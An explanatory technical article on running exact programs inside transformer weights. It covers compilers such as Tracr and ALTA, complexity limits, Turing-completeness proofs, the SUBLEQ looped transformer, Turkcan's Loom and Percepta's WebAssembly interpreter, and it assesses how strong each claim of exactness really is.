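# Executing exact programs inside transformer weights

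## What it means to run a program inside a transformer

Language models are transformers, neural networks whose behaviour depends on a very large set of fixed numbers called weights. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a small transformer, built at the company Percepta, whose weights contain a working computer. Given the instructions for 3 + 5, the network writes a trace, which is a record of each machine step, and then the answer, 8, without using an outside calculator.

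Weights normally come from training, in which an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts them until the network predicts its data well. A network that predicts well can still make mistakes in a long calculation, where one wrong digit near the start makes everything after it wrong. Several researchers have therefore skipped training for this kind of work and calculated the weights directly from a program or a circuit. They have built arithmetic circuits, processors with their own instruction sets and, in one case, a second, smaller language model inside transformers this way. The reported scores are often exactly 100 percent, but their significance depends heavily on what was measured.

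### How a transformer produces its next token

A transformer works on tokens, the units that software splits its input into. In ordinary text, a token is a word or a piece of one, but a designer can choose other units. Percepta's trace uses byte values and markers that commit each step. In *LM2*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) added 8,192 tokens to an existing model, one for each pairing of 64 characters with 128 positions in a repeating cycle.

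The network uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every possible next token, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. In *Virtual Machinations*, Meijer writes this computation as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next one. Under greedy decoding, the surrounding software always appends the highest-scoring token to the sequence and runs the network again, so the choice of token is not random.

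Each position in a transformer's input sequence has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that list and adds the result back to it. Compiled weights are calculated from a program by a fixed procedure, without training examples. In a network with such weights, the entries in the list can come with names, like variables, unlike those in a trained network. Lindner and colleagues' *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler of this kind. One of its sample programs computes the fraction of previous tokens that are the letter x, using a residual stream with 14 entries. Twelve hold the encoded input, one records whether the current token is an x, and the last holds the fraction.

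Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions, and it works as a lookup. The position doing the reading produces a query, $q$. Each position $j$ that it may read from (in a language model, itself and the earlier ones) offers a key, $k_j$, and a value, $v_j$. The score of position $j$ is the dot product $q \cdot k_j$, which is large when query and key match, and the reader receives a weighted sum of the values:

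$$\sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\lambda\, q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{\lambda\, q \cdot k_i}}$$

The second formula is softmax, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply it favours the best match. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) uses this lookup to fetch instructions. It writes each address as ten digits, each +1 or −1. The program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, is the query, and the stored addresses are the keys. The right address matches the query in all ten digits and scores 10, while an address with one wrong digit scores 8.

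With $\lambda = 1$ that gap is too small. An address that differs from the match in one digit would get about 14 percent of the match's weight. A ten-digit address has ten such neighbours, so together they would outweigh the match, and the machine would fetch a blend of instructions. Turkcan sets $\lambda$ to 10, which cuts each neighbour's weight to about two billionths of the match's. Tzamos uses hard-max attention, which removes the remainder by giving all the weight to the best-scoring position. If several positions tie, the head averages their values.

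The other part of a layer, the feed-forward network, does the arithmetic and logic, one position at a time. A common building block is the function relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Two copies make a yes-or-no test:

$$\mathrm{relu}(z - \theta + 1) - \mathrm{relu}(z - \theta)$$

For whole numbers this equals 1 when $z$ is at least the threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. If $\theta = 5$, an input of 4 gives 0, an input of 5 gives 1, and an input of 9 gives 5 − 4, which is also 1. Chawla and Dhiman build every hidden neuron of their embedded model from this pair, and Turkcan's subtraction circuit uses three such pairs for each bit of the answer. An input of 4.5 gives 0.5, so these designs depend on values staying whole, and rounding is the main threat to that.

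A blog post from MIT's Poggio Lab compares attention to a fuzzy read from memory and the feed-forward network to a processor. The comparison is nearly literal for compiled weights, because a designer set them to make the layers work this way, but it is a hypothesis about what the layers do in a trained model.

Language models also store the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, which saves computing them again at every step. Each new query must still be compared with every stored key, though, so the work per token grows with the length of the trace and the total work grows with its square. That is a serious problem for a program of a million steps, and much of Percepta's engineering goes into searching the cache faster. Looped transformers avoid the growing cache by taking their own output as their next input. In Turkcan's default version, the entire machine, including its program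 and memory, is a fixed-size table of 155 by 1,024 numbers.

### Where the program sits

Four different arrangements go by some version of the phrase "the model runs the program".

The simplest way to run a program inside a transformer is to compile a fixed function into its weights. The network does one job, and a different job needs new weights. Examples include the x-counter from *Tracr* and the circuits in Sah's *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), which add signed six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication to two existing language models. Sah's circuits compute fixed functions in a fixed number of layers, which is less than the title suggests, and he notes that open-ended loops would need a machine that works through a trace.

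Percepta and Turkcan instead compile an interpreter, a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions one at a time. The weights hold the instruction set, and the program is supplied as data, either as input tokens in Percepta's machine or as entries in the table of numbers in Turkcan's. The same weights can then run programs that play Snake, sort a list or solve a Sudoku. Giannou and colleagues showed this idea earlier for looped transformers in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, where the input acts as a punchcard that holds both the instructions and the memory.

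A network can also learn to imitate execution from examples. Gradient descent pushes its outputs towards those of the real machine, but nothing in the method guarantees that the network learns the exact rule rather than a good approximation. After fine-tuning on 12,800 arithmetic examples, Sah's two language models solved 42.2 and 61.7 percent of six-digit problems, compared with 99.17 and 100 percent for the circuits compiled into the same models. The fine-tuning ran for only 400 steps, so the low figures are weak evidence about what more extensive training could achieve.

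Deployed assistants commonly call an external interpreter instead, so the network specifies a calculation but does not perform it. For 3 + 5, the language model generates a one-line Python command and then pauses. Software outside the network runs the command and inserts 8 into the text, and the model continues generating from there.

A paper's terminology does not reliably show which arrangement it uses. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) describes functions "compiled" into a small neural file that runs on a fixed "interpreter". The interpreter is a learned language model with 600 million parameters, and the functions are deliberately fuzzy, so neither term implies exactness.

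Percepta's own account is also a little unclear about whether the weights were constructed or trained. Tzamos once writes that the model "learns" its interpreter, and the project page for *Loom* lists the origin of Percepta's weights as "Constructed or trained, unspecified". The evidence from the code favours construction. Percepta advertises its repository as a way to compile programs directly into transformer weights, and *mlx-transformer-vm*, an outside port of that code, lists "analytical weight construction" among the original components it has yet to reproduce.

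Chawla and Dhiman deliberately mix two of the arrangements. They train a small story generator under tight integer constraints, then compile it into a larger pretrained model, the host. Compilation makes the host reproduce the generator's stories faithfully, so the quality of those stories depends on the generator's training.

### Deterministic, exact, correct and general

A calculator that always shows 9 for 3 + 5 is deterministic, because the same input always gives the same output, but it is wrong. If the manufacturer checks it against a reference program with the same bug, the calculator is exact, because it matches its reference, but still wrong. An exact calculator is correct only if its reference computes what the user wanted. Suppose someone then fixes the bug in both and tests every sum of two one-digit numbers. How general the result is depends on whether it holds for all inputs,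 including 3,000 + 5,000, or only for those tested.

Determinism is the easiest of these to get. Greedy decoding gives it in all four arrangements, as long as the hardware does its arithmetic the same way each time and any external program is itself deterministic. Even text that looks random can be deterministic. Chawla and Dhiman found that their generator repeated itself badly under plain greedy decoding, with 64 percent of 16-character stretches in the samples having already appeared earlier in the same sample. Adding a fixed table of small offsets to the character scores reduced that to 4 percent, and the same starting point still gives the same story every time.

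A claim of exactness means little unless it specifies a domain of inputs and a number format. On 1,200 six-digit problems, one of Sah's compiled circuits scored 99.17 percent in BF16, a 16-bit format, which is about ten wrong answers. With the same intended function, the circuit scored 100 percent in FP32, a 32-bit format.

A system can run a program exactly and still perform poorly. Chawla and Dhiman's compiled generator matched its integer reference on every character in the 300-character runs they checked. But the reference predicts the next character correctly at only 76.0 percent of positions in stories it has not seen, and in the stories it generates, it becomes unclear who is who within a few sentences.

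Tzamos says of Percepta's Sudoku demonstration that the transformer's execution is correct if the compiled solver is correct. This is a very strong claim about exactness, since it covers every puzzle and not only a benchmark, but whoever wrote the solver is still responsible for making it correct. Similarly, when a language model writes a program, Python may run the code flawlessly and the code may still answer a different question from the one the user asked. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in compilers, argues that any workflow in which a language model directly modifies code needs a separate validation step, unlike one that relies on a traditional deterministic compiler.

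Generality is the hardest to establish by testing, and the evidence for it varies widely between parts of Turkcan's machine. Turkcan proves that the subtraction circuit is correct for numbers of any width, provided every input digit is exactly +1 or −1. He also ran the 8-bit version on all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs.

The complete machine passed 111 tests, which is much weaker support. Its default memory has 64 slots of 8 bits each, so it can hold $2^{512}$ different contents, too many to enumerate. The machine also has a known flaw in its FIND instruction, which returns a value's memory address and relies on the value occurring exactly once. If the value occurs twice, attention averages the two addresses, and the average is not a valid address. The compiler that translates C programs for the machine does not check for duplicates.

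To assess a claim that a transformer runs programs exactly, readers therefore need to know which of the four properties each experiment establishes, and for which part of the system. The part can matter as much as the property. In the smaller of Chawla and Dhiman's two systems, the host model judges whether the user wants a story and, if so, forwards the message to the compiled generator. In a test, it forwarded all 30 story requests, but also 4 of the 30 other messages, including a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower. The system would answer that question with a children's story even if the generator matched its reference on every character.

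## Turning a program, or a whole instruction set, into weights

A program can be turned into a transformer's weights only if it consists of operations that a transformer can perform. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language built around those operations. Every value in RASP is a sequence with one entry per input position, and every operation on these sequences corresponds to something an attention head or a feed-forward network can do.

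### From source code to attention heads

RASP's elementwise operations change each position on its own, as a feed-forward network does. Two other operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together make one attention head, which moves information between positions. `select` compares two sequences and marks, for each position, the positions it should read. `aggregate` then averages another sequence over the marked positions. To reverse "hey", a program selects, for each position, the position equally far from the other end, then aggregates the letters to get "yeh".

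The x-counter from *Tracr* takes three lines of RASP:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Suppose the input is x, a, c, x. The first line produces 1, 0, 0, 1. The second compares position numbers and produces a table in which each row marks one position and everything before it:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

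The third line averages 1, 0, 0, 1 over the marked entries of each row. The results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4, the fraction of x's seen so far at each position.

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a program like this needs, but did not set out to calculate the actual weights. The Tracr compiler calculates them. It represents the program as a graph that runs from the input tokens and position numbers to the output. Because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed, it can list in advance the values that each node might take. It translates each node separately into an attention block or a feed-forward block, and places every block in a later layer than the blocks it depends on. Each variable gets entries in the residual stream that no other variable may use. Finally, the compiler converts the arranged blocks into ordinary weight matrices.

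In the counter, the first feed-forward layer computes `is_x`, and the next attention layer carries out the remaining two lines. Tracr's template always alternates attention and feed-forward layers, starting with attention, so the compiled model also has an attention layer at the start and a feed-forward layer at the end that do nothing.

Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr scores selected positions 1 and all others 0, then multiplies the scores by 100. An unselected position then receives less than $10^{-43}$ times the weight of a selected one. Softmax weights must also add up to 1, but a RASP program may select no positions. Tracr therefore requires a marker at the start of every input and can give it a score of one half, so that a head reads the marker only when no other position is selected.

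Tracr uses the same marker to count selected positions. The head averages over the marker, which has the value 1, and the $w$ selected positions, which have the value 0. The result is $x = 1/(1+w)$, and the next feed-forward layer recovers the count as $1/x - 1$. Averaging ones over the selected positions alone would give 1 regardless of the count. For the letter l in "hello", the head returns 1/3 and the feed-forward layer turns it into 2.

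### Loops and rules in ALTA

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) adds them with a new language and compiler, built partly to study what transformers can and cannot learn through training. The compiler turns the body of a loop into the weights of one layer, which the transformer applies repeatedly until a stopping condition holds.

Their example computes parity, which is whether a row of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Each position stores a parity bit, which starts as the input bit, and a "done" bit, which starts at 1 only in the first position. In each layer, attention heads fetch both bits from the left-hand neighbour. If the neighbour is done and the position is not, the position's new parity is 1 when the two parity bits differ and 0 when they match, and the position becomes done. For the input 1, 0, 1 the run looks like this:

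| | Parity bits | Done bits |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| After one layer | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| After two layers | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last parity bit is 0 because the input has two 1s. An input of $N$ bits needs $N-1$ layers, but they all have the same weights.

ALTA also describes the feed-forward network differently from Tracr. Tracr turns a function of several variables into a lookup table with an entry for every combination of values, so a table covering every five-letter string over 26 letters has 11,881,376 entries. ALTA stores a list of transition rules instead. For example, one parity rule sets the parity bit to 1 if the position is not done, its neighbour is done, the neighbour's parity is 1 and its own is 0. Each rule gets one hidden unit, and a variable that no rule matches keeps its value. A program that recognises 1,000 five-letter words therefore needs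 about 1,000 rules rather than millions of table entries.

ALTA comes with an interpreter that runs the same programs symbolically. Shaw and colleagues say that the compiled transformer matches the interpreter, apart from numerical approximation error. If a program uses position numbers, as parity does, its author must tell the compiler the maximum number of positions, so the compiled model has a maximum input length even though the algorithm has none.

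### Why one pass is not enough

A program can run for any number of steps, but a transformer without a loop has a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) used a standard class of circuits called TC⁰ to prove a limit on what such a transformer can compute.

These circuits consist of threshold gates, which take any number of bits and output 1 if at least $k$ of them are 1 or, in the other version, if at most $k$ are. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it with a fixed number of levels, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length.

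Parity belongs to TC⁰. For each odd $k$, one gate tests whether at least $k$ bits are 1 and another tests whether at most $k$ are. A second level checks whether both tests succeeded for the same $k$, and a final gate checks whether that happened for any $k$. The circuit has three levels regardless of the number of bits, so parity does not strictly need ALTA's loop.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies in uniform TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers and its internal numbers have at most $O(\log n)$ bits, where $n$ is the number of input tokens. ("Uniform" means that one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths.) The precision assumption is mild, since $\log_2 n$ is 11 for GPT-3's 2,048 tokens and real models use 16 or 32 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) considers precision far beyond what is practical.

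The limit exists because a transformer processes all positions at once but its layers one after another. The number of layers therefore fixes the length of its longest chain of dependent operations, however long the input is. Running an arbitrary program for as many steps as the input has symbols is as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If one pass could do this for every input length, TC⁰ and P would be the same class, which complexity theorists doubt but have not disproved. Merrill and Sabharwal show that, if the two classes differ, one pass also cannot solve systems of linear equations in general.

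The theorem applies only as inputs grow without bound, so it does not rule out any small case. Sah's six-digit arithmetic circuits, which finish in a fixed number of layers, are compatible with it.

It also does not apply to a transformer that reads its own earlier output, as language models do when they generate text. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) relates the added power to the number of tokens emitted before the answer. If that number grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, the transformer stays within L, the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory. A linear number is enough to recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check in one reading. A polynomial number gives exactly P, according to the survey of earlier results in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026).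 These results describe what some set of weights can do and, as the 2023 paper warns, do not show that training will find those weights.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) outlines the usual proof, in which the transformer carries out one step of a machine per stage and records the machine's state in the tokens it emits. Each pass is still shallow, but it can build on the one before. Percepta's machine, with its growing trace, works this way. A looped transformer gets the same benefit without emitting anything, because 1,000 passes through eight layers amount to a chain of 8,000 layers.

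### What the Turing-completeness proofs assume

Papers on these constructions often say that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that for every function a computer can compute, some transformer computes it. The term comes from the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and an endless tape for memory. A deployed transformer has finite memory, because its numbers have a fixed number of bits and its context window, the longest sequence it can read at once, has a fixed length. Every proof of Turing-completeness therefore has to let some resource grow, such as the numerical precision or the context length.

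Pérez and colleagues gave an early proof that transformers are Turing complete in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the proof assumes infinite precision and arbitrarily powerful feed-forward networks. Infinite precision lets a single number hold unlimited information, which is impossible with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers.

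Later proofs need much less precision. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) assumes $O(\log(n + r))$ bits for an input of length $n$ and $r $ emitted steps. For a million steps, that is about 20 bits times a constant. Some proofs also alter the architecture. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares earlier proofs and notes that Merrill and Sabharwal's version for language-model transformers uses a stricter attention mask than the standard one. It also says that most of these papers never explicitly round their intermediate values, so its figures for the precision they need are partly estimates. This lack of rounding is a considerable gap for exact execution on real hardware.

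In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), Li and Wang keep the precision and the number of parameters fixed and let only the context window grow. Their transformer simulates a Post machine, which reads symbols from the front of a queue and writes new ones at the back. By cycling through the queue repeatedly, a Post machine can compute anything a Turing machine can. A context window that drops its oldest token as it gains a new one works much like this queue. The window only has to be as long as the memory the program uses, whereas earlier proofs suggested that it had to grow with the running time. Turkcan credits Jiang and colleagues (2026) with settling the question for softmax attention.

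*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a transformer with fixed precision cannot be Turing-complete, which appears to contradict Li and Wang's result. In its proof, rounding to a fixed number of bits eventually makes the encodings of distant positions repeat, so the network can no longer tell those positions apart. The two theorems apply to different settings, and Li and Wang's depends on being able to choose a longer window for a program that needs more memory.

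Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of this literature does not establish Turing-completeness. If the window or the precision grows with the input, the theorem describes a family of transformers, one for each input size, but people deploy a single model. They propose studying the fixed model together with the software that decides which tokens it sees next, and they find that this software largely determines the result. If the software replaces old text with a summary whenever the window fills up, the system has constant memory. If it slides the window and appends each new token to a stored sequence, the memory grows linearly with the input. If it can run Python, the system is Turing-complete regardless of what the transformer does.

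This objection is convincing as a point about wording, and it applies to the machines described below. Each has a fixed number of memory slots, so it is strictly a finite machine, like every physical computer. The universality theorems do not show whether these machines execute their instructions exactly, which is a separate question.

### A computer with one instruction

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* gives explicit weights for a machine with a single instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ(a, b, c) subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the machine jumps to instruction c; otherwise it moves to the next instruction. With enough memory, programs made only of this instruction can compute anything a computer can.

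The machine's entire state is a table of numbers, and each column is one position of the transformer's input. The first columns are a scratchpad, the next are memory, and the rest hold the program, one instruction per column. As in Loom, every column includes its address as a sequence of +1s and −1s, and the scratchpad holds the program counter, encoded the same way. Each pass through the transformer executes one instruction and updates the table.

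A small invented example has 16 columns and four-bit numbers. Columns 0 to 3 are the scratchpad, 4 to 7 are memory, and 8 to 15 hold instructions. Column 4 contains the number 5, column 6 contains 3, and the program counter is 9. The instruction in column 9 is SUBLEQ(4, 6, 12).

| Stage | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Look up address 9 | 4, 6 and 12 enter the scratchpad |
| Read | Look up addresses 4 and 6 | 5 and 3 enter the scratchpad |
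| Subtract | Turn 5 into −5, then add 3 | −2 |
| Write | Copy the result to address 6 | Column 6 changes from 3 to −2 |
| Branch | Test whether −2 is zero or less | The program counter becomes 12 |
| Correct | Move every entry back to −1, 0 or +1 | Small errors disappear |

If the two numbers had been the other way round, the result would have been 2 and the program counter would have moved to 10.

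The fetch and read stages use attention as a lookup. Giannou and colleagues use the same matrix for queries and keys, so the scratchpad column matches itself as well as the target column. Softmax splits the weight equally between the two, and the head returns the average of the old scratchpad value and the target value. The feed-forward network then doubles this average and subtracts the old value to recover the target value. If the old bit was −1 and the target bit is +1, the average is 0, and $2 \times 0 - (-1) = +1$.

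Subtraction uses two's complement, the binary format that ordinary processors use for negative numbers. The number 5 is 0101. Flipping every bit gives 1010, and adding 1 gives 1011, which represents −5. Adding 3, which is 0011, then gives 1110, which represents −2.

For the branch, the network needs a flag that is 1 when the result is zero or negative. With $N$ bits $b_N, \dots, b_1$ stored as ±1 and $b_N$ as the sign bit, this formula works:

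$$\text{flag} = \mathrm{relu}(b_N) + \mathrm{relu}\Big(1 - N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\Big)$$

The first term is 1 for negative numbers. The second is 1 only when every bit is −1, which is the code for zero. (The preprint prints $1 + N$ in the second term, which would be positive for every number and is presumably a slip.) The next program counter is then

$$p_{\text{next}} = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(p_{PC+1} - \text{flag}) + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(p_c - (1 - \text{flag})) - 1$$

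applied to each bit of the address separately. When the flag is 1, the first relu is always zero and the formula returns $p_c$, the branch target. When the flag is 0, the second relu vanishes and the formula returns the next address in sequence.

The correction stage lets the machine run for a long time. Softmax leaves a tiny error in every lookup, and over thousands of passes these errors could add up until a bit became ambiguous. Because every entry should be −1, 0 or +1, a feed-forward layer can return drifted entries to their correct values before the next instruction, as long as they have drifted by less than a chosen tolerance, which must be below one half.

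A program stops with a final instruction that subtracts 0 from a memory slot containing −1 and branches back to itself. The transformer keeps running, but the table no longer changes.

Giannou and colleagues say this machine has nine layers with two attention heads, while Turkcan counts ten layers for the same design. Either way, the number of layers does not depend on the length of the program. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) describes a looped network of 23 feed-forward layers that runs SUBLEQ without attention.

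The nine-layer machine is supported by a proof that assumes the feed-forward arithmetic is free of rounding. Giannou and colleagues also generalise SUBLEQ so that other functions, including matrix multiplication and square roots, can replace subtraction. Some of the programs they build from it, such as matrix inversion, are only approximate, so not all of these larger machines execute programs exactly.

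### Loom: 22 opcodes and one subtractor

Programs are long when the instruction set has only one instruction. To add $x$ to $y$, a SUBLEQ program subtracts $x$ from an empty slot to get $-x$, subtracts that from $y$, and then clears the slot for reuse, so one addition takes three passes through the transformer. Turkcan's Loom has 22 opcodes, including SUBLEQ, and does an addition in one pass through eight layers.

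Loom supports 22 opcodes with one subtraction circuit, instead of building a circuit for each opcode and choosing between their answers. Loom's second layer prepares two numbers whose difference is the opcode's result. In the table below, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers at the instruction's two addresses.

| Opcode | Wanted result | Start from | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUB | $b - c$ | $b$ | $c$ |
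| ADD | $b + c$ | $b$ | $-c$ |
| INC | $b + 1$ | $b$ | $-1$ |
| MOV | $c$ | $c$ | 0 |
| AND | $b$ AND $c$ | $b$ AND $c$ | 0 |

The last row shows that the saving depends partly on which layer does the work. For AND, the second layer has already computed the answer, and the subtractor only passes it on. With 8-bit numbers, the second layer uses about 340 of its 640 available hidden units, while the subtraction layer needs 80.

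Loom's subtractor does in one layer what takes the SUBLEQ machine three. To find one bit of $a - b$, it ignores all higher bits of both numbers and takes the difference $D$ of what remains. If the bit's place value is $P$, the answer bit is 1 when $D$ lies between $-P$ and $-1$ or between $P$ and $2P - 1$, and 0 otherwise. For 3 − 5, or 0011 − 0101, the four bits come out as follows:

| Place value $P$ | Remaining parts | $D$ | Answer bit |
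|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 − 5 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 − 5 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 − 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 − 1 | 0 | 0 |

The result is 1110, or −2, as before. Each output bit depends only on the inputs, so one layer can compute them all at once. Six ReLU units per bit are enough to test for the intervals.

The other layers follow the pattern of the SUBLEQ machine. The first fetches the instruction, the second reads the operands and interprets the opcode, and the third follows pointers (memory slots that contain the address of another slot). The fourth subtracts, the fifth writes the result, and the sixth and seventh work out the next program counter. The eighth corrects errors, but only where a value is within 0.1 of −1 or +1.

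Loom distinguishes SUBLEQ from the other 21 opcodes without an extra field in the instruction. Columns 0 to 31 are scratchpad, so a program never needs to use them as SUBLEQ operands. If the first of an instruction's three numbers is below 32, the second layer treats it as an opcode.

In the default version, 32 of the 1,024 columns are for scratchpad, 64 for memory and 928 for instructions. Since the table never grows, every step takes the same amount of computation. However, a program's data must fit into 64 memory slots of 8 bits each, unless it uses one of the two other configurations, which have 160 and 224 slots.

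Each step takes a constant amount of time, about 10 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX 4080 graphics card. Turkcan's Snake game needs about 84 steps for each move, or 0.84 seconds, and his ray-casting shooter needs about 500, or five seconds. For interactive use, he also provides an ordinary interpreter that runs the same instructions without the transformer.

The Sudoku solver shows how much the choice of opcodes matters. It searches by trial and error, so it constantly writes to squares whose positions it works out as it runs. The STORE opcode, which writes to an address held in memory, lets the compiler express each write in four instructions. Without STORE, the compiler must generate a separate branch for every square the write might affect, which adds about 400 instructions to the program per write for an 81-square grid. Using STORE shrinks the whole solver from 1,085 instructions to 284,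 and it fits into the smallest configuration, which has 512 columns.

STORE and the corresponding read instruction, LOAD, do not check addresses. In the default version, memory slots are numbered 0 to 63, but an 8-bit pointer can go up to 255. A pointer of 70 leads to a column in the instruction area, and Turkcan describes the result as undefined. Loom's execution is therefore exact only for programs that keep their pointers in range.

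The machine passed all 111 of Turkcan's tests. Of these, 42 cover individual opcodes, fewer than two per opcode on average, with positive, negative, zero and overflowing values and with branches both taken and not taken. Another 19 cover SWAP and other operations in which several attention heads write at once, including the edge case of swapping a slot with itself. The remaining 50 are C programs that run for up to 1,000 steps, such as ones that compute Fibonacci numbers and greatest common divisors.

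The transformer and the ordinary interpreter gave identical results on every program Turkcan tested, which is good evidence that the weights implement the instruction set as he intended. The evidence is weaker for long runs, because a trial-and-error Sudoku search can easily need more than 1,000 steps, and Turkcan reports the solver's length but not how many puzzles it solved. The machine also ran on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, but he reports only one test there, in which the INC opcode raised a stored 5 to 6.

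## Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter and its step-by-step trace

Percepta's machine works like an ordinary language model and can only append tokens to a sequence, whereas the SUBLEQ machine and Loom overwrite a table of fixed size. Tzamos compares the sequence to a notebook whose earlier lines can be reread but never changed. To get a variable's current value, the machine has to find the line where that value last changed, and a long program can produce millions of lines.

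The post on Percepta's blog, *Field Notes*, is dated 11 March 2026 and credits Tzamos "with others at Percepta". It is a company announcement, not a peer-reviewed paper, and it ends by inviting job applications.

The network is tiny, with 7 layers, a residual stream of 36 numbers and 18 attention heads per layer, so each head has queries and keys of only two numbers. The dimensions in the post's sample code imply 63,504 weights in the seven layers, plus those that convert tokens into numbers and back. The feed-forward layers can multiply two computed values, using units of the form $\mathrm{relu}(g) \times v$.

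The model has the layout of a standard transformer, and Tzamos calls it a completely standard transformer in PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks. But the construction relies on hard-max attention, while PyTorch's stock attention uses softmax. *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, an outside project inspired by the post, needs custom code to run some heads in a hard-max mode and others in a summing mode.

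### The trace for 3 + 5

The transformer's weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C and C++ can be compiled to. WebAssembly is a stack machine, so most instructions take their inputs from the top of a stack of values and put the result back there.

The program for 3 + 5 has four instructions: push 3, push 5, add, and output the result. Every instruction has room for a 32-bit number, written as four bytes with the lowest byte first, so 3 becomes `03 00 00 00`. Instructions that need no number have four zero bytes.

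| Instruction | Tokens in the trace | Change in stack depth | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i32.const` 3 | `03 00 00 00`, commit | +1 | 3 |
| `i32.const` 5 | `05 00 00 00`, commit | +1 | 3, 5 |
| `i32.add` | `08 00 00 00`, commit | −1 | 8 |
| `output` | `out(08)` | not shown | not shown |
| end of program | `halt` | not shown | not shown |

On the first line, the transformer looks up the first instruction, copies its four bytes one token at a time, and emits a commit token, which records that the stack has grown by one value. It does the same for 5. On the third line, it reads the top two values and emits the four bytes of their sum. The commit token now records a stack change of −1, because one value has replaced two. The last two tokens output the answer and stop the machine.

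Four bytes and a commit token make five tokens, the maximum Tzamos gives for any instruction. Each commit token also has two flags, `sts=1` and `bt=0`, which he does not define. They plausibly stand for "store to stack" and "branch taken", since all three of these instructions store a value and none jumps.

The example is too easy to show how the transformer handles a carry between bytes, as in 255 + 1. The bytes of that answer are `00 01 00 00`, and the second depends on a carry from the first. Since the transformer emits bytes one at a time, it must either retain the carry or recompute it. The post does not explain which it does.

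### Finding the current instruction by adding up changes

The trace contains changes in the stack depth but not the depth itself, so the transformer has to add up the changes. It computes the program counter, which Tzamos calls the instruction pointer, and the depth of nested function calls the same way.

Attention produces averages, and the machine turns an average into a sum. If every position has the same key, all the scores tie, and a hard-max head returns the average of every value so far. Multiplying that average by the number of positions, $t$, gives the total:

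$$t \times \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\Delta_j = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\Delta_j$$

After `i32.add`, the trace is 15 tokens long. The three commit tokens have the values +1, +1 and −1, and the other twelve can have the value 0. The average over all 15 tokens is 1/15, and multiplying it by 15 gives 1, the correct stack depth. The program's tokens come earlier in the sequence and can also have the value 0. They make $t$ larger and the average smaller, but the product stays the same. A multiplying unit in the feed-forward layer can calculate the product, with $t$ as the gate and the average as the value.

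An ordinary instruction contributes +1 to the program counter. If the first instruction has address 0, the sum after three instructions is 3, which is the address of `output`. A jump contributes the difference between the two addresses, so a loop that goes back from instruction 9 to instruction 4 contributes −5.

A computer cannot represent 1/15 exactly in binary, so the product may differ slightly from the whole number, and the design works only if that error stays harmless as the trace grows.

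### Looking up an address with two numbers

Tzamos describes each attention head as an array shared by the whole trace. At each token, the head writes one value at some index and may then read one value from that index or another. The values can be tokens in the trace or results that earlier layers have computed.

A head with one number in its key could not do this. Its score would be the query times the key, which always favours the largest or the smallest key, so no query could pick out an address in the middle. A second number solves the problem. Each write to address $j$ gets the key $(2j, -j^2)$, and a read from address $i$ uses the query $(i, 1)$. The score is then

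$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2$$

The first term is the same for every key, and the second is zero only if $j = i$. The right address therefore always wins. For a read from address 3, the scores are:

| Address $j$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with $-j^2$ | 0 | 5 | 8 | **9** | 8 |
| Score with $+j^2$ | 0 | 7 | 16 | 27 | **40** |

The last row is there because a text copy of Tzamos's post from 22 March prints the key as $(2j, j^2)$, without the minus sign. With that key, every lookup would select the highest address. The text beside the formula calls the squared term a penalty, so the missing sign is almost certainly a mistake by the author or the copyist. Oskar Austegard, a software architect, rebuilt the machine from the post using the key with the minus sign, and described the work in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* on austegard.com.

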